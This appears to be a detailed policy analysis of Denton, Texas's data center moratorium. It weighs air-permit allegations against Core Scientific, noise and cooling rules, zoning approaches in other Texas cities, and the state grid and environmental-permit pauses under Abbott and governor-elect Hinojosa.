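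Backup generators alone could put a Denton site over 25 tons. If the limits that Floodlight added up are annual, as is usual in air permits, they average about 1.2 tons a year per generator. At that rate, the 22 generators in Core Scientific's August 2024 plan, which covered only the first two AI buildings, would have a combined limit of about 26 tons. Actual limits depend on engine size and permitted running hours, so this estimate does not prove that the site is a major source, but it makes the state's allegation plausible.

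Critics say data centers get minor permits too easily. Kathryn Guerra, who worked at TCEQ before joining the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Simon that the agency grants them very quickly and "often without the public knowing." A major permit normally involves an extensive environmental review and public participation. It also requires stricter pollution controls, according to a legal notice described in E&E News' *Greens threaten lawsuit over two Texas data centers*.

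TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. Each permit may comply on its own, but the critics' main complaint is that companies divide one large source into several small ones.

In a San Antonio dispute over that point, the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) and two other groups accused Vantage Data Centers and its power supplier, VoltaGrid, of wrongly treating connected equipment as separate minor sources. The two sites have 423 MW of gas-fired generation and 151 diesel generators. Two environmental groups later sued in federal court, according to Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*. Texas Public Radio (2026) noted that the legal notice preceding the suit did not establish any violation.

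### The state's case against Core Scientific

The KERA News account of the Denton case, as quoted in Isom's Morning Coffee, names only two of the alleged violations: excessive emission rates and the lack of a federal permit for major sources. It does not identify the equipment, pollutants, dates or any proposed penalty, and includes no response from the company.

The backup generators are the most likely source of air pollution from the campus, because its main power comes from DME and neither the computers nor the air-cooled heat exchangers burn fuel. The city has a separate gas-fired power plant next door, so a high pollution reading in the neighborhood would not by itself show which site was responsible.

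Of the two allegations, excessive emissions are the more direct evidence of harm. They mean that some equipment released pollution faster than its limits allowed. The effect on neighbors would depend on how far the emissions exceeded those limits and for how long. A single failed engine test would be much less serious than months of operation above the limit.

How serious the missing permit is depends on which federal permit the state means. If it is an operating permit, the site may have lacked some monitoring and reporting without emitting any more pollution. If it is a construction permit for a major source, Core Scientific may have installed its equipment without the stronger pollution controls and offsets that such a permit can require. KERA News's wording could describe either, although "federal permit" is closer to TCEQ's usual name for the operating permit.

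The two allegations could also have a common cause. Core Scientific expanded its AI plans in stages, and generators that qualified as a minor source for two buildings could have become part of a major source as the campus grew. Emissions above a cap could have had the same effect. Neither explanation necessarily means that the company set out to avoid a major permit.

The case is still an allegation, but it carries more weight than a complaint from campaigners because it comes from TCEQ, the agency that issues the permits. Critics usually accuse TCEQ of being too lenient with data centers. The agency has also shown that it can handle the federal permitting process for data centers. Its *Federal Operating Permit* (2026) covers the Sharka Data Center in Ellis County, south of Dallas.

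A decision may take a long time. Advocates told KTTZ (2026) that TCEQ was overstretched as the number of AI data centers grew. Public Citizen found that half of the roughly 260 enforcement cases the agency had removed from its backlog list over two months were still active and had no agreed order. The Denton council may therefore have to finish its new rules before it knows the outcome. Because Core Scientific is its tenant, the council could ask the company for the generators' test results and operating hours in the meantime.

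### Noise

Residents have complained about a constant hum from cooling equipment, but published accounts of the Denton debate include no sound measurements, so it is hard to tell how far the noise carries or whether it is loud enough to disturb sleep. The complaints are still relevant evidence because a steady low sound can bother people even at a moderate volume.

Dry cooling may make the noise worse because it saves water by using fans to move large amounts of air. QumulusAI has promised a quieter system but has not yet built one in Denton. The noise residents hear will depend on the fans, their speed on hot days and the distance to the nearest homes.

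TCEQ has no authority over noise, according to the University of Houston Law Center, so residents cannot expect its air pollution case to address the hum. The city could measure sound at the edge of the Core Scientific campus, by day and at night, with the cooling fans running and during a generator test, and use the results to set a noise limit for later sites.

### If a future site makes its own power

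Data centers cause air pollution through their backup generators and through the power plants elsewhere that supply their electricity. Denton's two sites buy renewable energy credits, but these do not change which plants are running. DSA Denton's claim that the sites would undo the city's climate efforts therefore depends partly on whether the credits count as a real reduction in emissions. Long-term contracts that lead developers to build new wind and solar farms would answer that claim better than the credits do.

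Future pollution also depends heavily on how data centers get their power. The Houston Advanced Research Center projects that statewide emissions of nitrogen oxides could rise 35 percent by 2031 if data centers connect to the grid and add wind and solar power on site, or nearly 400 percent if they rely on conventional gas plants on site (Martinez, 2026, *Texas data centers could undo years of progress on air pollution*). These are statewide scenarios for a rapidly growing industry, not forecasts for Denton.

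OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, west of Fort Worth, uses that design. Its developers have built 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators and want to add 41 more turbines, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026). The campus also uses closed-loop cooling, with an initial fill of 8 million gallons, the San Marcos Daily Record reported. A data center can therefore use little water for cooling and still be a large source of air pollution.

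Denton's shortage of transmission capacity could encourage a similar proposal there. A company that cannot get more than 75 MW from DME before 2031 might offer to build its own gas plant, which would avoid adding load to the city's lines and could still comply with the closed-loop requirement. The company would need air permits from TCEQ, which resumed approving them for data centers in November after a pause ordered by Abbott (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Residents near such a site would live beside engines that run every day, whereas Core Scientific's generators are mainly for emergencies.

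## Whether new zoning rules make a pause unnecessary

A data center that ran on its own gas plant could meet Denton's closed-loop rule, but the council could refuse it if the city required a specific-use permit for every data center. Rumohr, Holland and Jester argued in August that permanent rules like the permit requirement were a better use of the council's time than a moratorium. Experience in other Texas cities mostly supports them. Lewisville and San Antonio changed their rules in less time than state law requires for a pause. But Denton had confirmed only part of its own new rules by December, which gave it more reason to stop taking applications.

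### What Denton changed

A zoning code lists types of buildings and sets whether an owner in each district may build them by right, only with a permit, or not at all. "By right" means that the city must approve a project that meets the written standards. If the code doesn't list data centers, staff have to treat them as the closest listed type. Lewisville used to treat them as warehouses, which owners could build by right, according to the Cross Timbers Gazette (2026).

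In 2022, the City of Denton's hearing notice *DCA22-0003 Data Center Code Amendments* proposed two new zoning uses, modular data centers and warehouse data centers. Some larger cities took years longer to address data centers in their zoning. Ruby (2026), in *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control*, reported that five Dallas council members were still seeking a data center category in August 2026. Austin adopted a definition on 3 December, along with a "no negative impact" standard for large sites, according to KWBU's *Austin approves regulations for large-scale data centers, sets 'no negative impact' standard* (2026).

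Denton's modular category was evidently in force by January 2026, when QumulusAI needed a specific-use permit for its site. The planning and zoning commission recommended the project 6-0, according to the City of Denton agenda, and the council approved it. A permit requirement therefore lets a council refuse a data center but does not make refusal likely. Residents complained during the 2026 campaign after a project had gone through this kind of review.

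In August, staff proposed extending the requirement to every data center in every district and making three other changes, which KERA News listed. Only one of the four proposals has clearly become law.

| Proposal in August | Effect | Status on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Specific-use permit for every data center | The council decides each project | Unclear |
| Fewer permitted districts | Some land closes to data centers altogether | Unclear |
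| Water and wastewater loading studies | The applicant shows what the project would add to the pipes and treatment plants | Unclear; staff said the city still needed study requirements |
| Closed-loop or free-air cooling | Developers cannot use the thirstiest cooling systems | Closed-loop requirement adopted |

The Dallas Focal does not date the closed-loop amendment, but places it after the September staff report that recommended it. If the council kept to its schedule, the rule took effect on 27 October. It is also unclear whether the final version still allowed free-air cooling, which uses outside air instead of a liquid loop.

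The closed-loop rule probably resolves most of the dispute about water. The City of Fort Worth estimates that a data center on 100 acres uses 4 million to 6 million gallons a month with evaporative cooling, and 300,000 to 1 million with a closed loop. Houses on the same land would use about 2 million. Denton's estimate for Core Scientific's 79 acres, with the campus's offices included, is consistent with the low end of the closed-loop range.

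The permit requirement matters more to whether a pause is needed. If it took effect in October, the moratorium mainly spares the council from judging applications before it has technical standards. If it did not, then without the moratorium a developer could have filed under the old rules in a district that still allowed some data centers by right, and kept those rules for the whole project.

### Permits in San Antonio, Lewisville and Irving

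San Antonio's council considered a moratorium and new zoning rules at the same meeting on 25 August. Council member Ric Galvan had asked for a review of data center growth and had signed a memo with two colleagues calling for a temporary halt, according to the City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction*. Staff advised against the halt and recommended changing the development code instead.

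Deceleration, a local news outlet, counted four council members for a moratorium, four against and three undecided. The state's three-fourths rule requires nine votes on an 11-member council, so the four opponents could have blocked the moratorium on their own. One of them, Rebecca Viagran, said a moratorium "would just be a patch." Another, Marina Alderete Gavito, warned that it would drive jobs away.

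The first draft of the zoning rules was lenient: it would have allowed data centers by right in seven kinds of commercial and industrial district, with a 500-foot buffer. Staff described the distance as a compromise but had no research to support it. Deceleration reports that one lobbyist wanted to remove the buffer entirely, while DeeDee Belmares of Public Citizen said it was too small.

The draft changed within a week. GEAA and Public Citizen (2026), two groups that had objected to approval by right, welcomed a version dated 31 August that required case-by-case authorization. On 29 October, the council voted to require its own permission for every new data center (Sundeen, 2026). A moratorium could not have started before late December, so San Antonio had a permanent rule about two months before it could have had a temporary halt. Denton's three opponents had expected the same to happen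 in their city.

Lewisville moved even faster. City officials proposed an ordinance in May, and the council adopted it on 15 June. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Lewisville sets ‘proactive’ limits on AI data centers before they arrive* that the ordinance keeps data centers out of residential areas and requires a special-use permit for each one. Residents get two formal chances to comment on every application. The city acted before any AI data center had arrived, so no determined applicant has tested the ordinance yet.

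Irving, west of Dallas, no longer allows data centers by right and now requires a conditional-use permit for them, according to Denton's staff. According to a comparison of Texas cities by the City of Angleton, south of Houston, Irving separates principal data centers, where computing is the site's main business, from accessory ones, such as a hospital's server room. The city allows accessory ones in certain commercial districts. The permit rule presumably applies to principal sites. Without a similar distinction, a Denton rule for "all data centers" could require council approval for an ordinary office's computer room.

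GEAA and Public Citizen suggested two other ways to classify data centers. A city could define a large data center as one that needs more than 25 MW, or create a separate category for data centers built beside their own power plants. The 25 MW threshold would suit Denton poorly because it would miss 20 MW sites like QumulusAI's, and several of those could use up DME's remaining capacity. The category for sites with power plants looks more useful, because Denton's transmission shortage gives developers a reason to generate their own electricity.

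Permits don't give a council standards for judging an application, which Rosendahl said Denton still lacked. Angleton's comparison points to a model in Missouri City, near Houston. That city's 2026 zoning package calls for an emissions assessment, a plan for fuel and hazardous materials, a traffic study, coordination with the grid, an estimate of utility demand and financial security for dismantling the site. It also sets a minimum distance of 500 feet from residential property lines and lets the city impose stricter limits on noise and operating hours. Denton could adapt much of this list, though DME would still have to work out how to assess requests for power on its own lines.

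### San Marcos closes every district

San Marcos used zoning to effectively ban data centers. A Texas moratorium could not have done this because it cannot prohibit a lawful land use, as the City of Fort Worth points out. In June 2026, San Marcos defined data centers in its development code and proposed to allow them only in the most intensive industrial category. It then removed them from that category too. Unlike a moratorium, the zoning change has no 90-day limit and no two-year bar afterward.

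Deceleration, citing a Texas Tribune article, describes this method as more likely to survive a lawsuit than an outright ban. That is plausible, because cities ordinarily use zoning to decide which uses belong in which districts. But a landowner could still argue that a city has no good reason to exclude a lawful business from every industrial site it has. There is no reported court decision on the San Marcos rule.

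Denton would lose more from such a ban than a city with no data centers would. Core Scientific and QumulusAI could probably continue under their existing approvals, but zoning codes commonly restrict expanding a use they no longer permit. The city is landlord to both companies and expects large tax receipts from one of them. Denton would also lose the chance to accept a small, quiet project that DME could easily serve, unless a later council rewrote the code.

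### Fort Worth's study before its pause

Fort Worth tried new rules first. Proposals that staff presented on 2 June would have limited data centers to industrial land and banned cryptocurrency mining in them. According to KERA News' *Data center moratorium takes first steps*, the zoning commission rejected the zoning changes 7-4 in July, and most members wanted stricter rules and more time to read them. Council members then called for a moratorium, and the council postponed its vote on the rules.

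On 11 August, the council voted unanimously to begin the moratorium process. It also created an advisory commission and began requiring applicants to prove that state regulators and ERCOT had approved their grid connection. The same day, it used its water utility's design rules to require closed-loop cooling throughout the utility's service area.

The commission had eleven voting members, including a data center executive, engineers, environmentalists and community organizers. It met six times between 4 September and 27 October and produced 19 recommendations. Eight continue what the city already does, five build on the June staff proposals, and six are new. The new ones would provide information or lead to further study: technical fact sheets, water meters for each use within a site, a trial study of low-frequency noise, easier access to generator records, an assessment of waste heat and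 a profile of the neighborhood around each proposed site.

Most of the stricter limits came from the June proposals, which include a minimum distance of 350 feet between data centers and sensitive neighbors and a system for setting, checking and enforcing noise limits. Fort Worth currently exempts industrial districts from its maximum sound levels, so the noise rules could make a considerable difference. None of the recommendations is binding until the council acts on it.

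Fort Worth's commission finished its work more than three months before the moratorium could begin, so the city did not need to stop taking applications to study data centers. It may still need to stop taking them while it turns the commission's advice into ordinances, but the council could also have used the winter to adopt the rules directly.

The council has moved its planned final vote on the moratorium from 16 February 2027 to 23 February. If it passes, the moratorium will run until 24 May, or until 22 August if extended. Meanwhile, Deceleration reports, the council has approved a site plan for a data center that was already in the permitting process. Four more proposed sites lie within the city limits. Caleb Roberts of the environmental group Downwinders at Risk warned in August that the long wait would encourage developers to push applications through.

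| City | Measure | Process began | Adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewisville | Permit for every data center | May 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 45 days at most |
| San Antonio | Council permission for every data center | 25 August 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 65 days |
| Denton | 90-day moratorium | 18 August 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 105 days |
| Fort Worth | 90-day moratorium | 11 August 2026 | 23 February 2027 at the earliest | At least 196 days |

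The comparison favors permits but slightly overstates their advantage. Lewisville and San Antonio gave themselves the authority to reject data centers, and a rule granting that authority is quicker to write than a full set of limits on noise, power and emissions. Denton's staff were trying to write both.

### Why Hill County's moratorium failed

Hill County, south of Fort Worth, had no zoning rules to use instead of a pause. On 12 May 2026, its commissioners voted 3-2 for a one-year halt on data center construction in the unincorporated parts of the county. A developer sued on 27 May, claiming more than $100 million, and the county withdrew the halt in June.

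RCM Hill, LLC's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) describes contracts to buy more than 800 acres of farmland for over $80 million. The company planned a 1,235 MW data center there, about three times Core Scientific's allowance in Denton. It mainly argued that the county had no power to impose a moratorium. A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, expressly or by necessary implication, and the company argued that none of them covered a halt on construction. It cited a 2023 attorney general's opinion that another county could not impose a moratorium on solar power.

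The commissioners had made it easy to argue that the measure was illegal. According to the complaint, County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the commissioners court, said "it's illegal" at the meeting and then voted for it. The county attorney told the members he did not believe they had the authority to pass it.

RCM Hill also claimed that the county had taken its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land that the county's appraisal district mostly valued at $7,100. Only a data center could justify that price, so a ban on building one would turn the contracts into a liability. The company also made a due process claim, because it had relied on a letter from Brassell when choosing the site. The letter confirmed that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit.

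The taking claim looks weaker than the claim about the county's powers. RCM Hill had spent nearly $1 million, so most of the $100 million must represent the value it expected from a project it had not started building. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building was not automatically a taking. Courts must weigh the circumstances, including the length of the delay and the owner's reasonable expectations.

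The complaint shows how a short halt can cause a long delay. ERCOT was about to study large power requests together in a process called Batch Zero. To take part, a developer had to attest by 10 July that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. RCM Hill could not attest to this during the moratorium, and it expected missing the deadline to delay the project by a year or more. It also had to post a $61.75 million deposit, and it said potential funders lost interest after learning of the moratorium.

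Denton has a much stronger legal basis for a moratorium than Hill County had. It is a home-rule city, so it can pass laws for the general welfare unless state or federal law forbids them. In its own complaint, RCM Hill contrasts this broad power with the narrow powers of counties. Texas law also gives cities an express procedure for moratoria, and Denton followed it. The argument that did most to end Hill County's moratorium would therefore fail in Denton.

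A developer could still bring a takings claim against the city, but it would be hard to win against a 90-day halt that spares existing projects. Weak written findings would probably be a greater legal risk than a demand for compensation.

Attempted bans in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, and in Hill County were each met with a lawsuit or the threat of one, according to Deceleration. The City of Granbury, in Hood County, drafted a zoning amendment that would prohibit data centers in every district except the industrial one, where they would have to meet additional standards. A city can use zoning to control data centers even where the surrounding county cannot, but its zoning does not apply to the open land outside its limits.

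### What a pause adds in Denton

If every data center in Denton now needs a specific-use permit, the moratorium adds fairly little inside the city limits. The main remaining risk is timing, because without the moratorium a developer who filed in December could have avoided noise or power standards that the council adopted in February. The council could have tried to set similar requirements as permit conditions, but it would have had to write them for that project and defend them without a general standard to cite.

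That is a reasonable argument for a pause, though not an urgent one, since DME's queue was empty in August. ERCOT's rules may also give the city some protection if later batches keep the condition RCM Hill described. A specific-use permit is discretionary, so a developer seeking a large connection would then need the council's consent before ERCOT would study the request.

The moratorium could make more difference in the utility service areas outside the city limits, where Denton's zoning does not apply. But even if the moratorium is valid there, it will end in 2027, and any new zoning rules will still stop at the city limits. Fort Worth's approach would last longer. If Denton wrote its cooling and power requirements into its terms of utility service, they could apply to customers inside and outside the city.

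This would also be the natural place for the missing DME procedure, which would set out how the utility studies a request, reserves capacity and sets a connection date. Such a procedure is not really a zoning rule, and DME might have been able to prepare it without a moratorium, although it would have had to keep accepting requests in the meantime. Rosendahl's best argument for the pause was about electricity, and new limits on where data centers can be built would not address it.

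By 1 December, Denton had already done most of the procedural work that the three opponents objected to in August, and adopting the moratorium took only one more vote. San Antonio never took on that work.

A 90-day pause would probably cost Denton little revenue, because DME probably cannot serve another very large site before its transmission lines improve, whether or not the city accepts an application this winter. The delay would matter more to a smaller project that the existing lines could support, or to a developer trying to meet an ERCOT deadline. Turning the industry away for good can be expensive, since Fort Worth has collected more than $83 million in property tax from data centers over five years.

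The more lasting drawback is the two-year bar on another moratorium. Its effect is limited because the slow procedure makes a moratorium a poor defense against a sudden rush. If several developers approach Denton in 2028, the city will have to rely on its permits and DME's connection rules, and both will work better if the council finishes them before this pause ends.

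## What the state government's own pause changes

In August, the three opponents of a city moratorium pointed to Governor Greg Abbott's new audit of data centers, KERA News reported. But the grid pause that came with the audit applies mainly to projects too large for Denton to serve. A later state pause on environmental permits also covered smaller projects, but it ended two weeks before Denton's moratorium began.

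### What Abbott ordered in August

On 3 August, Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission (PUC), the state agency that oversees ERCOT, to audit every data center going through ERCOT's connection process before "any data center project moves forward," according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Projects that fail to meet the requirements will not get a grid connection.

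Developers must disclose who owns the project, what tax breaks or other public money they expect for it, and how much power and water it will use. They must also describe any on-site power plant, the cooling system, and measures to protect neighbors, such as noise controls and setbacks.

ERCOT set up two reviews to carry out the order and described them to the PUC on 20 August (ERCOT, 2026). In the first, it checks whether data centers of 75 MW or more qualify for Batch Zero, the joint study of large power requests that RCM Hill had feared missing. The second is a community impact review for data centers of 25 MW or more.

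The halt is narrower than Abbott's announcement suggested. ERCOT stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. Construction could continue, and sites between 25 and 75 MW could keep connecting. In April there were 157 requests from sites in that range, totaling about 8,766 MW. The pause directly held back 17 larger sites, totaling 6,608 MW, that needed only ERCOT's final approval.

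Operating data centers are exempt, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*, so Core Scientific's active buildings in Denton can keep running. It is less clear how ERCOT would treat the 94 MW that DME had yet to connect in April. But Building A is not due to open until May 2027, so a pause that ends this winter should not delay it.

The order doesn't require city councils to do anything. But ERCOT sends its questions through the utilities that connect data centers, so DME would have to respond if it had a project of the relevant size. Fort Worth's council chose to go further, voting 10-1 to require proof of PUC and ERCOT approval for predevelopment and building permit applications, KERA News reports. Denton could have considered a similar rule in August, although that rule would have done little about small sites that don't need ERCOT's approval.

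ERCOT plans to file both reports on 10 December, and the PUC intends to discuss them a week later. Because the energization pause lasts until the first review is complete, it was probably still in force when Denton voted on 1 December. The state's separate pause on environmental permits ended in November.

### Why ERCOT has 474 gigawatts of requests

When Abbott ordered the audit, ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts (GW), over five times the state's record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the new requests. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* put the total at 438 GW in late May and reported a warning from senior grid officials that the number is much less informative than it appears.

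Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, reported that ERCOT considers its own demand forecasts wrong because so many data centers request connections before they have a firm project. If those forecasts were right, Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years.

Some projects may also appear more than once, because a company that wants one data center can request power at several sites and build at whichever gets it first. State law requires the PUC to make large customers disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, and the agency has until December 2026 to finish the rules, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

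A request is the first of several stages, which Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* lists as "requested, qualified, studied, contracted, allocated and ultimately energized." The 17 sites waiting for final approval in August made up 1.4 percent of the 474 GW requested. ERCOT also listed 23 large customers, totaling about 8,800 MW, that could connect in the first half of 2027. Even if all 40 projects connect, they will account for about 3 percent of the requested power. More will follow in later years, but most of the total is still a long way from construction.

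Deposits should remove some of the weaker projects. RCM Hill's $61.75 million deposit for 1,235 MW is $50,000 per megawatt. At that rate, developers would have to deposit $23.7 billion to keep all 474 GW in the queue. ERCOT also filters projects through technical checks. It reviews computer models of how sites would behave on the grid, and only about 18 percent of the first 290 were acceptable as submitted.

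The 474 GW figure is therefore a poor guide to how much Texas will build, and it is almost useless for estimating demand in Denton. DME's empty queue in August is much better evidence.

### The pause on environmental permits

On 21 September, the day before Denton's first hearing, Abbott told TCEQ to stop issuing permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board finished their reviews. TCEQ's permits cover air pollution from a site's equipment and stormwater runoff during construction. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) gives no minimum size for the projects affected, so the pause could have stopped a 20 MW site as well as a 400 MW one.

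The pause did not stop all permitting. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps energy projects, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. An automated filing system had cleared some of the construction permits. TCEQ suspended 17 approvals and disabled the system, which Foxhall (2026) reported on 21 October in *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*. Developers then had to file on paper so that staff could check each application.

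Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called his pause "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it the day after the vote. The pause ended nine days later than she predicted, on 13 November, when Abbott's office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. TCEQ was issuing permits again by Monday, 16 November.

TCEQ spokesperson Laura Lopez said in a written statement that the agency "has resumed its normal permit review process" and would evaluate applications under state and federal law. The statement appears in The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune story.

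Public Citizen objected in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that TCEQ had restarted without telling the public. Kathryn Guerra, who runs the group's TCEQ campaign, said the agency had not shared ERCOT's findings or explained how it would use them. The group called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

Guerra has a good point about the timing. In his September letter, Abbott told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review," but by mid-November ERCOT had only collected the data. It had answers from 433 of 465 projects, enough for a meaningful analysis, but its report was almost four weeks away. The reported notice to TCEQ also doesn't mention the water board's review.

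Waiting for the report might not have changed many permits, though. TCEQ must judge an air permit under air pollution law, so a finding of noise or heavy grid use would not normally be grounds to refuse one. The University of Houston Law Center notes that Texas has no state law on where data centers may go, which leaves the air permit as the main state approval for large sites that generate their own power.

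One of the first approvals after TCEQ's pause was for that kind of site. Mesa, citing Politico, describes an air permit for a roughly 750 MW gas plant to serve SpaceX's proposed data center in the Rio Grande Valley. ERCOT's pause on connections would not stop a data center that never connects to the grid, so TCEQ's pause had been the main state limit on such projects.

### What the governor-elect has promised

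Gina Hinojosa has promised to stop data center approvals until the Legislature passes new laws. In July, her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) urged Abbott to impose a moratorium by emergency executive order until lawmakers met. The day after the election, Foxhall's *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (2026) confirmed that Hinojosa wanted a moratorium lasting until the January session.

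Read literally, that moratorium would end before Hinojosa could impose it, because the Legislature convenes on 12 January 2027 and she takes office on 19 January. Drusch (2026) also reports in *When will incoming Texas Gov. Gina Hinojosa take office?* that she will be sworn in a week after most lawmakers. But she told KTAB News before the election that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits" and last "until we pass those laws," which could mean several months.

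Hinojosa has reason to follow through. Public anger over data centers contributed to the Democrats' victory, according to *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026). In the last days of the campaign, she vowed to "stop the data center takeover" (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*). Since winning, she has told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers but objects to how they take advantage of Texas. That leaves room for a deal with developers, although analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think the restart of permits has made an early one less likely.

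A governor controls data centers mostly through state agencies. Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose who chairs the PUC and TCEQ. She can also nominate new commissioners as seats open, but the Senate has to confirm them. Through the agencies, she could try to delay grid connections and environmental permits. Zoning and building permits are local decisions. An emergency order barring cities from issuing their own permits would go further than Abbott did, and developers would probably challenge it in court.

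### What the Legislature could change

According to *With Democrats in control, how will Gina Hinojosa govern?* (Guo, 2026), Democrats will control the state government in 2027, so Hinojosa has a realistic chance of passing her program. She wants developers to show that households won't pay more for power or water. She also wants to ban nondisclosure agreements, require licensed union labor, end subsidies and give communities a say in where data centers go.

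Repealing the sales tax exemption for large data centers has the clearest support of the proposals. Twenty-three of the 31 state senators back it, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance committee. Repeal would make Texas less attractive to developers but would not change what a city can regulate. Core Scientific's Denton campus is registered with the state for the exemption, so the company has a stake in whether the final bill protects existing projects.

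Giving local governments a say in where data centers go would matter more outside Denton than inside it, where the council already has zoning power. If lawmakers gave counties power over data centers, Denton County could regulate sites that the city's zoning doesn't cover. Denton itself would gain more from changes to the moratorium law, such as adding electricity to the list of essential public facilities or restoring the temporary halt that House Bill 2559 removed.

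The session could also reduce local control. Abbott's audit collects information on cooling, noise and setbacks, which lawmakers could use to write statewide standards. Denton could keep stricter rules if those standards were minimums, but the council could lose some of the rules it is now writing if the state standards replaced local ones. Hinojosa could veto such a bill, and her promise of a local voice suggests she would be reluctant to sign it.

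New state laws may come too late to help Denton during its pause. The 2027 regular session can last at most 140 days and must end by 31 May, a day after the latest date Denton's moratorium can expire. Most bills passed in the spring would take effect on 1 September, so the council will probably have to finish its own rules before it knows what the state requires.

### Core Scientific's project in Hunt County

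Core Scientific has a more immediate interest in the state's decisions at its Hunt County campus, where it reportedly filed plans in November for a $1.3 billion building. If the building needs a new grid connection of 75 MW or more, the company cannot switch it on while ERCOT's pause lasts. If it needs an air permit for backup generators, TCEQ has been able to issue one since 16 November, but Hinojosa could halt those permits again from 19 January. The company would have had about nine weeks between those dates to get any permits it still lacked.

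If the Hunt County site lies outside city limits, local government will have as little power over it as Hill County had, and the state's decisions will matter far more than any local vote. Core Scientific would need approvals from both the state and the city for a new data hall in Denton.

### Whether the state's action makes Denton's pause redundant

The state and city pauses stop different steps in a project:

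| Pause | What it stops | Data centers covered | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Switching on grid power | 75 MW or more | 3 August 2026 | When the eligibility review is complete; report due 10 December |
| TCEQ | Air and stormwater permits | No reported minimum size | 21 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Denton | Applications to the city | New data centers of any size | 1 December 2026 | 1 March 2027, or 30 May if extended |
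| Hinojosa's proposal | "Any new permits" | Not yet defined | 19 January 2027 at the earliest | When new state laws pass |

ERCOT's pause adds almost nothing in Denton. It starts at 75 MW, and Puente thought DME probably had no capacity for projects above that size anyway. ERCOT lets through the sites that DME might be able to serve. The medium-sized requests in its April count averaged 56 MW. A 20 MW project like QumulusAI's is too small even for the community impact review.

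ERCOT's approval comes at the end of a project, when the buildings are nearly ready, while Denton's moratorium stops a developer at the start. A company applying to the city this winter would probably not need to switch anything on until 2028, long after the audit is over.

The audit was not a substitute for a city moratorium because neither of Abbott's orders stopped developers from filing applications with Denton. A developer could have filed in October, while TCEQ's permits were on hold, and kept the right to build under Denton's old standards once the hold ended.

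Hinojosa's moratorium could overlap much more with Denton's. If it covered air permits, it could hold up almost any data center with diesel generators, whatever its size. Both could be in force from 19 January to 1 March. If regulators lift the grid pause at their 17 December meeting, Denton's would be the only one of the four in effect for about a month before 19 January.

The council must announce any extension hearing by mid-February, almost four weeks after Hinojosa takes office, and should know more about a state freeze by then. But even a strict freeze might not stop developers from filing with the city. If Denton's technical standards and DME's connection procedure are still unfinished in February, the council will have the same reason to extend its moratorium whether or not the new governor has imposed a freeze.
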